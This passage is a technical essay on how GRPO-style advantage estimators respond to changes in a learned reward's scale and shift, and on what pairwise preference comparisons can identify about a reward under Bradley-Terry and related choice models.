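With leave-one-out advantages, a small difference in reward leaves the policy close to the reference. With z-scored or rank-based advantages, a gap of 0.01 moves the policy as far as a gap of 1, even if the smaller gap is only an error in the reward model. Z-scoring moves the policy furthest because, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, it acts like a penalty coefficient of $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the reward. That standard deviation shrinks as the policy settles on one answer, which weakens the penalty. When the policy gives that answer 99.96% of the time, the standard deviation is 2% of the reward gap.

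### A KL penalty inside the reward

Some implementations subtract the penalty from each response's reward before computing advantages. The estimator then receives

$$r_i - \beta k_i, \qquad k_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} .$$

For leave-one-out advantages, multiplying the reward model's scores by $a$ still has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. But z-scored and rank advantages are no longer invariant to this scaling. The new total is $a\left(r_i - \frac{\beta}{a}k_i\right)$, and z-scoring cancels the $a$ in front but not the one inside the bracket.

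In the running example, the first response scores 0.1 and the fifth scores 0.0. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.04 and that $k_i$ is 4 for the first response and 0 for the fifth. The first response's total is then 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, so it ranks below the fifth, whose total is 0. If the reward model's scores double, the first response's total becomes 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, and it ranks above the fifth. Even an estimator that ignores every strictly increasing map of its input reacts when the scores double, because the scores are only part of that input. Only shifts of the scores cancel with all three estimators.

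When all the scores in a group are equal, only the penalty differs between responses. Z-scoring then cancels $\beta$, just as it cancelled the size of the penalty for an extra zoom among correct answers, so the responses that have drifted furthest get full-sized negative advantages however small $\beta$ is.

### The stabilizing constant

Implementations of z-scoring usually divide by $s + \epsilon$ instead of the standard deviation $s$, to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal. This multiplies every z-score by $s/(s+\epsilon)$. With $s = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the factor is 1/1.1, so the advantages shrink by about 9%. If the rewards were ten times as large, the advantages would shrink by only about 1%. The invariance to shifts remains exact, but the invariance to rescaling becomes approximate and fails when $s$ is very small. When $s$ is far below $\epsilon$, the advantages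 are approximately the mean-centred rewards divided by $\epsilon$.

The size of the constant varies between implementations. Ichihara and colleagues use $10^{-4}$ in their sample code, a hundred times the value in the CorrGRPO code. The effect also depends on whether the code adds the constant to the standard deviation or to the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a constant of $10^{-6}$ shrinks the advantages by 0.1% in the first case and by 29% in the second.

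For right-or-wrong rewards the constant hardly matters, since in a group of eight the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33. It matters more when correct answers differ only by a tiny penalty. In the earlier group of twelve correct answers, a constant of $10^{-4}$ changes the z-score of the response with the extra zoom from −3.32 to −3.30 if the penalty for the zoom is 0.1, but to −0.72 if the penalty is 0.0001.

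Methods that z-score reward components separately need a constant in each denominator. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, describes a version of GDPO with such constants. A component whose standard deviation equals the constant counts half as much as one with a much larger spread. Rescaling a component with a very small spread therefore changes the balance between components, which the normalization was meant to prevent.

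### Clipping the policy ratio and clipping the reward

PPO and GRPO often take several steps on the same batch of responses. To stop the policy from moving too far from the one that generated them, they use a clipped objective. Let $u$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(uA,\ \operatorname{clip}(u,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\big),$$

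where the clip function keeps $u$ between $1-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. The reward enters only through $A$, so any change that preserves the advantages preserves the whole expression. If the advantages double, the expression doubles too, and at a given policy clipping affects the same tokens. Hu, Jing and colleagues use this property to show that CorrGRPO keeps the direction of each group's gradient, and they prove the same for DAPO, which has different upper and lower limits.

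Clipping the rewards is different because it compares them with fixed limits before any baseline has removed the arbitrary constant. Clipping the running example's rewards to between −1 and 1 changes only the highest one. If every reward were 2 higher, all five would be at least 1, so clipping would make them equal and every advantage would be zero with all three estimators. Adding only 0.95 would make the first and third responses tie, since both rewards would exceed 1 before clipping.

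If a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, clipping rewards at fixed limits removes different parts of the reward on different prompts for no good reason. A developer who wants to limit the influence of extreme scores can clip the advantages instead. Computing the advantages already cancels the shift, and z-scoring also cancels the scale, so clipped advantages ignore at least the same changes as unclipped ones.

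### Adam and the size of the gradient

Developers rarely use the gradient directly as the step. The usual optimizer for language models is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of the squared gradient. The step is proportional to $m/(\sqrt v + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is again a small constant. If every reward from the first step on is $\varphi$ times as large, leave-one-out gradients are also $\varphi$ times as large, and the step becomes

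$$\frac{\varphi m}{\varphi\sqrt v + \epsilon} = \frac{m}{\sqrt v + \epsilon/\varphi} .$$

In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Fontana, Simoni and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a common factor doesn't change AdamW's update if the objective has no KL penalty or other regularizer and the constant $\epsilon$ is negligible. The proof is for a general objective with mean-centred advantages that covers ten GRPO-style methods. AdamW's weight decay doesn't interfere, because AdamW applies it separately from the gradient.

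Both conditions can fail. With a KL penalty in the loss, only part of the gradient scales with the reward, so Adam can't cancel the factor and the effective penalty coefficient still changes. Adam's constant is $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, but Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$. For a weight whose gradient is typically $10^{-6}$, the larger value reduces the step to about an eleventh of the learning rate, and doubling the rewards then makes the step 83% longer.

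Adam also takes time to adjust when the scale changes during training, for example because a developer switches to a reward model with larger scores. Suppose the gradients are steady and suddenly become ten times as large. With the decay rates that Ichihara and colleagues used in their translation experiments (0.9 for $m$ and 0.99 for $v$), the steps are about twice their previous length after ten updates and still 25% longer after a hundred.

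Momentum also weakens the clipped objective. Once clipping has reduced a token's gradient to zero, $m$ still contains earlier gradients, and Fontana and colleagues prove that Adam keeps moving the policy further into the clipped region. This doesn't affect the invariance to a common factor, because the factor cancels in these steps too.

Under Adam and without a KL penalty, leave-one-out advantages therefore lose most of their dependence on a common reward scale. Most of the difference in size between GOPO's advantages and z-scores also disappears. But Adam can't undo a factor that differs between prompts, because it receives only the batch gradient, which sums the contributions of all prompts. Suppose a summary prompt contributes a gradient of 1 to some weight and a poem prompt contributes −0.6. The total is 0.4, and on its first step Adam raises the weight by the full learning rate. If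 the poems' rewards double, the poem prompt's leave-one-out contribution becomes −1.2, the total becomes −0.2, and Adam instead lowers the weight by the same amount. With z-scored or rank advantages, the doubling wouldn't change the poem prompt's gradient.

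## What do comparisons between responses identify about a reward?

Ignoring a change of reward loses no information if the comparisons behind the reward can't reveal that change. Two reward functions that predict the same probability for every comparison fit any amount of data equally well, so the data can't determine which one is right. How many reward functions fit equally well depends on what we assume about the judges' mistakes.

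Economists have the same problem with utility, a number that measures how much a person values an option. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call a utility function ordinal if every strictly increasing map of it represents the same preferences, and cardinal if only the positive affine maps do. Rewards learned from comparisons can be ordinal, cardinal or somewhere in between. The table lists the cases from the strongest assumption to the weakest.

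| Assumption about the judges | What the probabilities fix within a prompt | Changes of reward that remain free |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, known noise | Every difference | Per-prompt shifts |
| Known link, unknown noise, the same for all prompts | Ratios of differences | Positive affine maps with a common slope |
| Known link, unknown noise that varies by prompt | Ratios of differences | Per-prompt positive affine maps |
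| Unknown link, rewards that fill an interval | Ratios of differences | Positive affine maps |
| Unknown link, a few responses | The order of the differences | Maps that keep this order |
| Noise that depends on the pair, or no noise | The order of the rewards | Strictly increasing maps |

### A logistic link with known noise

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic link with a noise scale of 1. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) work out which rewards it can't distinguish. Their method, DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a per-prompt shift $f(x)$, the relation Wu and colleagues used to test PPO. Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, both in the Bradley-Terry model and in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to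 rankings of several responses. In the Plackett-Luce model, a judge picks a response as best with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. Adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies every exponential by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels from the numerator and denominator of each probability.

Lemma 1 shows that per-prompt shifts are free. To see that nothing else is, suppose that $r$ and $r'$ both predict that response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $p$. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so we can invert it:

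$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = r'_i - r'_j .$$

If this holds for every pair, $r'$ is $r$ plus a constant for that prompt. In the running example, the third response beats the first in 94.8% of comparisons, and the only reward gap that gives this percentage is 2.9.

The argument needs two conditions. First, comparisons must link all the responses. If judges compare A with B and B with C, the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. But if they compare only A with B and C with D, each pair has its own free constant. Most datasets are close to this second case. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Taken alone, these data fix only the gap within each pair.

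The reward model connects responses that were never compared, because it computes every reward from the text with the same network. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the fitted reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The result depends on smoothness, which lets a comparison of two responses give information about similar responses that no judge has seen.

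The second condition is that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If one response always wins, its log-odds of winning are infinite, so no finite reward gap fits exactly. Training can then keep improving the fit by widening the gap.

Sun and colleagues also suggest asking judges to compare responses to different prompts. If the Bradley-Terry model also holds for those comparisons, the comparisons link the prompts, and one constant for all prompts replaces the separate constant for each prompt. But it's less clear what a judge means by preferring a summary of one article to a poem about something else.

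A convention can also fix the constants. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is a policy. The probabilities of $\pi$ must sum to 1, and this determines the constant for each prompt. DPO's implicit reward therefore has a definite zero, but the zero comes from the formula and not from the judges.

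Even the differences depend on a convention. The Bradley-Terry model has another common form,

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}, \qquad u = e^{r},$$

which gives identical probabilities. Here the free change is multiplication of all the $u$ for a prompt by a positive constant. In the running example, the third response leads the first by 29 times as much as the first leads the fifth when we measure in $r$, but by about 180 times as much when we measure in $u$. Baccelli and Mongin describe a utility function as relatively cardinal if it is unique up to positive affine maps only within a given format of representation. A Bradley-Terry reward is unique in the same relative sense. The comparisons fix the gaps in $r$ once we have decided that differences in reward determine the probabilities.

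### An unknown noise scale

With a noise scale $\tau$, the model becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right).$$

Sun and colleagues show one way such noise can arise. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right), their differences follow the logistic distribution, and $\tau$ is the scale of the biases.

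A gap of 2 with noise 1 and a gap of 4 with noise 2 both give a win probability of σ(2), or 88%. More generally, if $(r, \tau)$ and $(r', \tau')$ predict the same probabilities, then

$$r'_i - r'_j = \frac{\tau'}{\tau}\,(r_i - r_j),$$

so $r'$ is a positive affine map of $r$ with slope $\tau'/\tau$. The map can have any positive slope, because we can always multiply the noise by the same number. Ratios of gaps are still fixed.

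If the noise is the same for all prompts, so is the slope. We then don't know the units of the reward, but we can compare reward gaps across prompts. For example, we can tell if the best and worst summaries are twice as far apart as the best and worst poems. Standard training sets $\tau = 1$, which in this case is only a choice of units.

Fixing $\tau = 1$ for every prompt distorts the fitted rewards if the noise varies between prompts. Suppose a summary prompt and a poem prompt both have the five rewards of the running example, but judges are twice as noisy on poems. The third poem beats the first in 81% of comparisons, while the third summary beats the first in 95%. A Bradley-Terry fit with $\tau = 1$ recovers the summaries' rewards but halves the poems' to 0.05, −0.5, 1.5, −0.05 and 0.0. The comparisons would be the same if judges were equally reliable on both prompts and the poems were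 closer in quality. Comparisons therefore leave each prompt's slope undetermined, as well as its constant.

### An unknown link

The logistic function is one possible link. If the annotators' biases differ by a normally distributed amount, the link is $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution. Sun and colleagues note that this gives the Thurstone model, which is older than Bradley-Terry. A win rate of 94.8% then corresponds to a gap of 1.62 and a win rate of 52.5% to a gap of 0.063. The ratio between the gaps is 26, compared with 29 under the logistic link.

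We could distinguish these two links with enough data, but it would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Under the normal link, the two gaps add up to 1.69, so the third response should beat the fifth in 95.4% of comparisons, compared with 95.3% under the logistic link.

Suppose instead that we know only that some strictly increasing function $F$ turns differences into probabilities. Gérard Debreu took up this case in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. As Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates the result, two conditions guarantee that there is a utility function $u$ with

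$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d),$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. The conditions concern only the probabilities:

1. The quadruple condition requires that $P(a,b) \ge P(a',b')$ exactly when $P(a,a') \ge P(b,b')$. Any utility function of this kind implies it, because $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(a') - u(b')$ rearranges to $u(a) - u(a') \ge u(b) - u(b')$.
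2. Solvability requires that there are no holes in the set of options. If $a$ beats one option 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, there must be options that it beats exactly 61% of the time, 75% of the time, and so on for every number in between.

Solvability rules out small sets of options. Ryan notes that the quadruple condition alone is not enough, as Dana Scott showed in 1964.

A rich set also explains why this utility is cardinal. Suppose that the rewards of the possible responses fill an interval, and that another reward $g(r)$ predicts the same probabilities through some other increasing link. Take any two rewards $s$ and $t$ and the reward $m$ halfway between them. The response at $t$ beats the one at $m$ exactly as often as the one at $m$ beats the one at $s$. Under the new link, equal probabilities still mean equal gaps, so

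$$g(t) - g(m) = g(m) - g(s), \qquad\text{or}\qquad g\!\left(\frac{s+t}{2}\right) = \frac{g(s)+g(t)}{2}.$$

An increasing function that sends every midpoint to a midpoint must be a straight line, so $g$ is a positive affine map. If the set is rich enough, not knowing the link therefore loses no more information about the reward than not knowing the noise scale. If all prompts share one link, they also share one slope, because a given win probability then corresponds to the same reward gap on every prompt.

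The rewards of real responses never quite fill an interval, and a handful of responses leaves large gaps. For the five responses in the running example, the probabilities determine only the order of the ten reward differences. If the other four rewards stay fixed, any top reward above 1.2 preserves this order. The top response's smallest lead, over the first response, is then still larger than 1.1, the largest difference among the other four. A top reward of 1.3 therefore fits the probabilities as well as 3.0 does, with a link that jumps from 75% at a gap of 1.1 to 95% at a gap of 1.2. The first response's reward of 0.1 is below the group mean if the top reward is 3.0, but above it if the top reward is 1.3. So even exact knowledge of all ten probabilities doesn't determine whether the first response is better than average.

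Adding a sixth response with a reward of 1.0 can remove most of this freedom. It beats the first as often as the fourth beats the second (71%), so the two gaps must be equal, and the sixth reward must be 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 under any link. The third beats the sixth as often as the sixth beats the second (88%), so the top reward must be 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0. Exact equalities are rare among real responses, but near-equalities narrow the range of possible rewards in a similar way.

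### Noise that depends on the pair

So far, how often judges err on a given prompt has depended only on the reward difference, but some pairs are harder to compare than others even when that difference is the same. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they chose each half the time. If their choices had depended only on the difference in utility, this even split would mean that the two equal rectangles had the same utility, and the inmates would have picked the larger rectangle equally often against either one.

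Choices between gambles show the same pattern. In an experiment with 21 Caltech students, researchers adjusted two gambles until each student found them about equally attractive. Students then compared each with a third gamble that was clearly better than one of the two. They chose the third gamble 95% of the time over that one and 78% of the time over the other. Choices between responses to a prompt could plausibly follow this pattern too, since it's easier to see that one summary improves on another when they differ in a single sentence than when they have different structures.

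The moderate utility model allows for such differences by dividing each gap by a distance:

$$P(i \succ j) = F\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{d(i,j)}\right).$$

The distance $d(i,j)$ measures how different the two options are and must satisfy the triangle inequality, $d(i,k) \le d(i,j) + d(j,k)$. He and Natenzon prove that the model can produce a given set of probabilities exactly when they are moderately transitive. That is, if $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, each at least half the time, then the probability that $i$ beats $k$ is either greater than the smaller of those two probabilities or equal to both.

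For any such data, the proof constructs a utility function that gives the options the evenly spaced values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and accounts for everything else through the distances and the link. On a finite set, the data therefore don't constrain the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

Three responses from the running example have rewards of 3.0, 0.1 and 0.0, for which the Bradley-Terry model predicts the win rates in the table. Evenly spaced rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the same win rates if the distances are chosen suitably.

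| Pair | Win rate | Original gap | New gap | Distance | New gap divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First over fifth | 52.5% | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Third over first | 94.8% | 2.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Third over fifth | 95.3% | 3.0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and the last column rises with the win rate, so an increasing link exists. In the original account, the first and fifth responses nearly tie because they are almost equally good, whereas in the new one it is because they are hard to compare.

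Every account of the comparisons puts the rewards in the same order. He and Natenzon prove that $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time exactly when $u_i \ge u_j$. With large enough constants, their construction also works for any other spacing of the rewards, so on a finite set the comparisons allow any strictly increasing change of reward and no other. Recovering the gaps between rewards requires outside information about the distances and the link, such as a measure of similarity between responses that also predicts how often judges confuse them.

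### Comparisons without noise

If judges never make mistakes, the better response wins every time, whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or 2.9. The comparisons then identify only the order of the rewards, because any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards predicts the same results. Judges who make mistakes can reveal more about a reward, since how often they err can depend on the size of the gap.

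Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove versions of this for tasks with many steps. Judges compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, by their return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. The first results assume that the noise is logistic with a known scale and that there are unlimited data:

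- If judges compare complete trajectories from the start of the task, the comparisons fix every return up to one constant. They don't fix how the reward is divided among the steps, because potential-based shaping can move reward between steps without changing the comparisons.
- If judges can also compare fragments of trajectories, the comparisons fix the reward of every possible step exactly, including its zero. An empty fragment has a return of 0 by definition, so comparing anything with it reveals an absolute value.

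The constant in the first result is the same for all starting states because judges may compare trajectories that start in different states. Judges normally compare responses only within one prompt, so in that case the constant varies between prompts.

Noiseless comparisons of fragments don't change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive constant. Depending on the task, they may also be unaffected by other changes. Apart from arbitrary changes to the rewards of impossible steps, these are at most the strictly increasing maps that keep zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues show that some tasks allow all of these maps, while others allow only multiplication by a positive constant. Because a return adds up several rewards, comparing returns can reveal something about the sizes of rewards, even when each comparison reveals only an order. This doesn't apply when a whole response receives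 a single reward.

Noiseless judges could still reveal the gaps between rewards if they compared lotteries. Suppose a judge compares getting the first response for certain with a lottery that gives the third response with probability $p$ and the fifth otherwise. A judge who cares about the expected reward is indifferent when $3.0\,p = 0.1$, or $p = 1/30$. If the third response's reward were 0.2, the judge would be indifferent at $p = 1/2$. Skalse and colleagues use a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that such comparisons determine the returns up to a positive affine map. Preference datasets for language models normally contain pairs of responses, not lotteries over them.

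Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. With a logistic link, we can infer a reward gap from a win rate, but that inference is only as well supported as the link itself.

### The case for learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to recover the gaps between rewards. They call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward $r$ does, which makes $\hat r$ a strictly increasing function of $r$. The order is enough to pick the best of several sampled responses.

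Learning an order also requires weaker assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators choose the better response with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the size of the gap, without specifying the shape of this function. As long as annotators do better than chance on each pair, the response that wins most of the comparisons is the better one. A reward model can then be an ordinary classifier that predicts, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison. The log-odds of this prediction serve as the reward.

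Their formal guarantee is weak, however. It puts a lower limit on how often the learned order matches the true order, given how often it matches the annotations. If the model agrees with 99.5% of the annotations and the annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, the theorem, with one natural choice of its constants, guarantees a match with the true order on only 70% of pairs. Real annotators are far less accurate. In Sun and colleagues' own illustration, where rewards are normally distributed with a spread equal to the annotators' noise scale, about 67% of the labels are right. The main argument doesn't need the theorem, because enough repeated comparisons would reveal the majority label for each pair, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

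The order of the responses is also not enough for every use of a reward. A policy that gives the second and third responses half the time each has an expected reward of 1.0, while always giving the first response earns 0.1. If we lower the top reward to 0.2, the order stays the same, but the mixed policy's expected reward falls to −0.4, so always giving the first response becomes better. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are not enough to choose an optimal policy when the environment is random.

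A KL penalty has a similar effect even when the environment is deterministic. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2.9 multiplies the third response's probability relative to the first by about 18, compared with the reference policy. A gap of 0.1 multiplies it by only about 1.1. Their Lemma 2 states that a per-prompt shift leaves this policy unchanged, because the added constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

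### Large gaps in finite data

All these results assume that we know the probabilities exactly. With real data, we have to estimate them, and large reward gaps of different sizes give nearly the same probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins 0.67% of comparisons when the gap is 5 and 0.09% when it is 7. The chance that it wins none of 100 comparisons is 51% in the first case and 91% in the second. If it wins none, the best-fitting gap is infinite, whether the true gap is 5 or 7.

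The standard error of a gap estimated from $n$ direct comparisons is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the win probability. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to bring this down to 0.2.

| True gap | Share of upsets | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 127 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 553 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 3,760 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 27,500 |

Sun and colleagues' error bound for neural reward models contains the same factor, because they divide the error in the probability by $p(1-p)$ to get the error in the reward difference. They conclude that judges should compare responses of similar quality. If two responses are 5 apart and a third lies halfway between them, comparing the third with each of the others takes about 1,430 comparisons in total, instead of the 3,760 needed to compare the two directly with the same precision. But this calculation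 adds two gaps, so it relies on the logistic link being right.

Reward models are rarely trained on the same pair twice. The size of a large fitted gap therefore depends heavily on how the network generalizes from other responses, on any penalty on large rewards, and on when training stops. The order of two responses that are far apart in reward is much easier to learn, because nearly every label agrees on it.

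### Annotators who disagree

A preference dataset usually pools labels from many people, who may want different things, so the fitted reward may not describe any one person's preferences. Suppose that half of the annotators assign two responses rewards that differ by 6, and the other half see no difference. The better response wins 99.8% of comparisons in the first half and 50% in the second, so it wins 75% overall. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a gap of 1.09, although the average gap is 3. The fitted gap is smaller because a win rate can't exceed 100%, which limits the effect of strong preferences.

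If annotators disagree about the order, the fitted order can contradict the majority. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, that the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and that annotators never make mistakes. A then beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B always beats C. No Bradley-Terry reward matches these numbers, so training settles for the best approximation. When each pair appears equally often, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response $i$,

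$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$. A higher fitted reward means a larger sum on the left, so the model ranks responses by their average win rate. In voting theory, this ranking is the Borda count.

On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. With A's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards of B and C are 0.31 and −1.24. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The result depends on which pairs the annotators see. If the dataset contained only comparisons of A with B, A's fitted reward would be 0.41 higher than B's.

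Pooling can even produce a cycle. He and Natenzon give the example of three equally sized groups that rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If each pair appears equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons on average, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward.

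## Which invariance fits a reward learned from comparisons?

An estimator should ignore every change of reward that leaves the comparisons unaffected. Otherwise, the update depends on something arbitrary, such as the constant that a reward model happens to add to all its scores for one prompt. Keeping the information that the comparisons do provide is also desirable, but other considerations can outweigh this. Discarding some of this information makes the update less informative but not arbitrary, which can be worthwhile if the information is very noisy.

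The table matches each assumption about the judges to the estimator whose invariance class equals the free changes.

| Assumption about the judges | Changes of reward that remain free | Matching estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, known noise | Per-prompt shifts | Leave-one-out or mean-centred |
| Known link, unknown noise, the same for all prompts | Per-prompt shifts and one common rescaling | Leave-one-out, divided by one scale for the whole batch |
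| Known link, unknown noise that varies by prompt | Per-prompt positive affine maps | Z-scored, in groups of three or more |
| Unknown link shared by all prompts, rewards that fill an interval | Per-prompt shifts and one common rescaling | Leave-one-out, divided by one scale for the whole batch |
| Unknown link, a few responses | Maps that keep the order of the differences | None of the three |
| Noise that depends on the pair, or no noise | Strictly increasing maps | Rank or average sign |

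With an unknown link and a few responses, z-scores ignore too little and ranks ignore too much.

### The Bradley-Terry case for leave-one-out

Under the Bradley-Terry model with known noise, leave-one-out advantages ignore exactly what the comparisons leave free. So does the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*$, by Lemma 2 of Rafailov and colleagues. The converse also holds. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, we can solve for the reward:

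$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore differ only in the last term, which depends on the prompt alone.

Z-scores and ranks ignore more than this, so under a KL penalty they treat a small reward gap between two answers like a large one. With leave-one-out advantages, the log-odds of the better answer equal the reward gap if the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 1$. The policy then gives the better answer as often as judges prefer it, which is 95% of the time for a gap of 2.9 and 52.5% for a gap of 0.1. With average signs, the log-odds are always 1, so the policy gives the better answer 73% of the time for both gaps.

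### From "trained on comparisons" to "only the order counts"

Choi and colleagues argue that training on preferences makes a reward model good for comparing two responses but poor for measuring absolute quality, so the policy update should use only the order of the responses.

The premise about absolute quality is right for the zero of the scale, but leave-one-out and z-scored advantages already ignore the zero. Between an absolute score and a bare order there are also the differences, and Bradley-Terry training does fit those. If a response wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another and the model puts the gap between them at $d$, the expected loss is

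$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. For $p = 0.75$, the best gap is 1.10, with a loss of 0.56. A gap of 3 gets the order right too, but its loss is 0.80. That's worse than giving both responses the same reward, which costs 0.69. So the training objective penalizes gaps of the wrong size, sometimes more than it penalizes having no opinion.

Sun and colleagues' argument for learning only the order has a similar limit. It holds for picking the best of several finished responses, but not under a KL penalty or when an action's results vary.

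To justify using only the order of rewards learned from comparisons, we therefore need another premise: either that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about how judges err, or that the fitted gaps are too inaccurate to use. Choi and colleagues assert something like this when they describe the magnitudes of reward differences as noisy, often biased and sensitive to distribution shift. But this is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the form of the training data.

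### Noise that differs between prompts

The best argument for z-scores is that judges may be less consistent on some prompts than on others. In the earlier example, noisier judgments halved the poems' fitted rewards. Leave-one-out advantages therefore give poems half the weight they should have, and z-scoring restores the full weight.

Z-scoring would do the same if the poems were closer in quality, which the comparisons can't rule out. Dividing by the standard deviation amounts to assuming that the sampled responses to every prompt differ equally in quality. A developer might also prefer the smaller weight for poems, because with the same number of labels, noisier judgments give a less reliable estimate of which poem is better.

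The argument is stronger when the scorer has no common scale. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for machine translation that reads all the translations in a group together, writes a comparison, and outputs a ranking with matching scores. The scores are local to the group. They mostly reflect style if all the translations are good, and serious errors if some contain them. A spread of three points can then mean a slight difference in style for one sentence and a mistranslation for another, so the size of the spread shouldn't determine how much a sentence counts in training. Yang and colleagues use the scores with GRPO, which ignores that size.

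Ranks would also suit this model, because its main training reward is the fraction of pairs it puts in the right order (a secondary reward keeps the scores well spread). Neither estimator can make the mistranslations count more than the stylistic differences, because the scores don't contain that information.

### Do reward gaps predict preference rates?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 1.1 higher than another's should win 75% of their comparisons. A reward model is calibrated if such predictions match the observed frequencies. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies.

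*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models. With models based on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 on a different benchmark, RewardBench. That is reasonably good, but the training settings had been chosen from those with an error of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near one half and were slightly overconfident when they predicted a clear winner.

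*WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real users' interactions, tests the gaps in another way, by discarding all pairs whose gap is below a threshold and recalculating accuracy on the rest. The gap indicates confidence reliably enough to decide which pairs to pass on to a stronger model or a human expert, which would be impossible if the scores gave only an order.

Other results are less favourable. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) examined reward models on RewardBench2, where a model scores four candidate responses and the Plackett-Luce model converts the scores into each response's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and varied by category. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and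 colleagues suggest that confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can ruin an answer.

Experiments by Thies and colleagues on older ranking datasets bear on whether a single score per response is the right model. Classifiers trained separately on each pair of items predicted preference rates well, but fitting one Plackett-Luce score per item to those same probabilities made calibration poor. The items were things like films, not language model responses, but this is what we'd expect if the noise depends on the pair.

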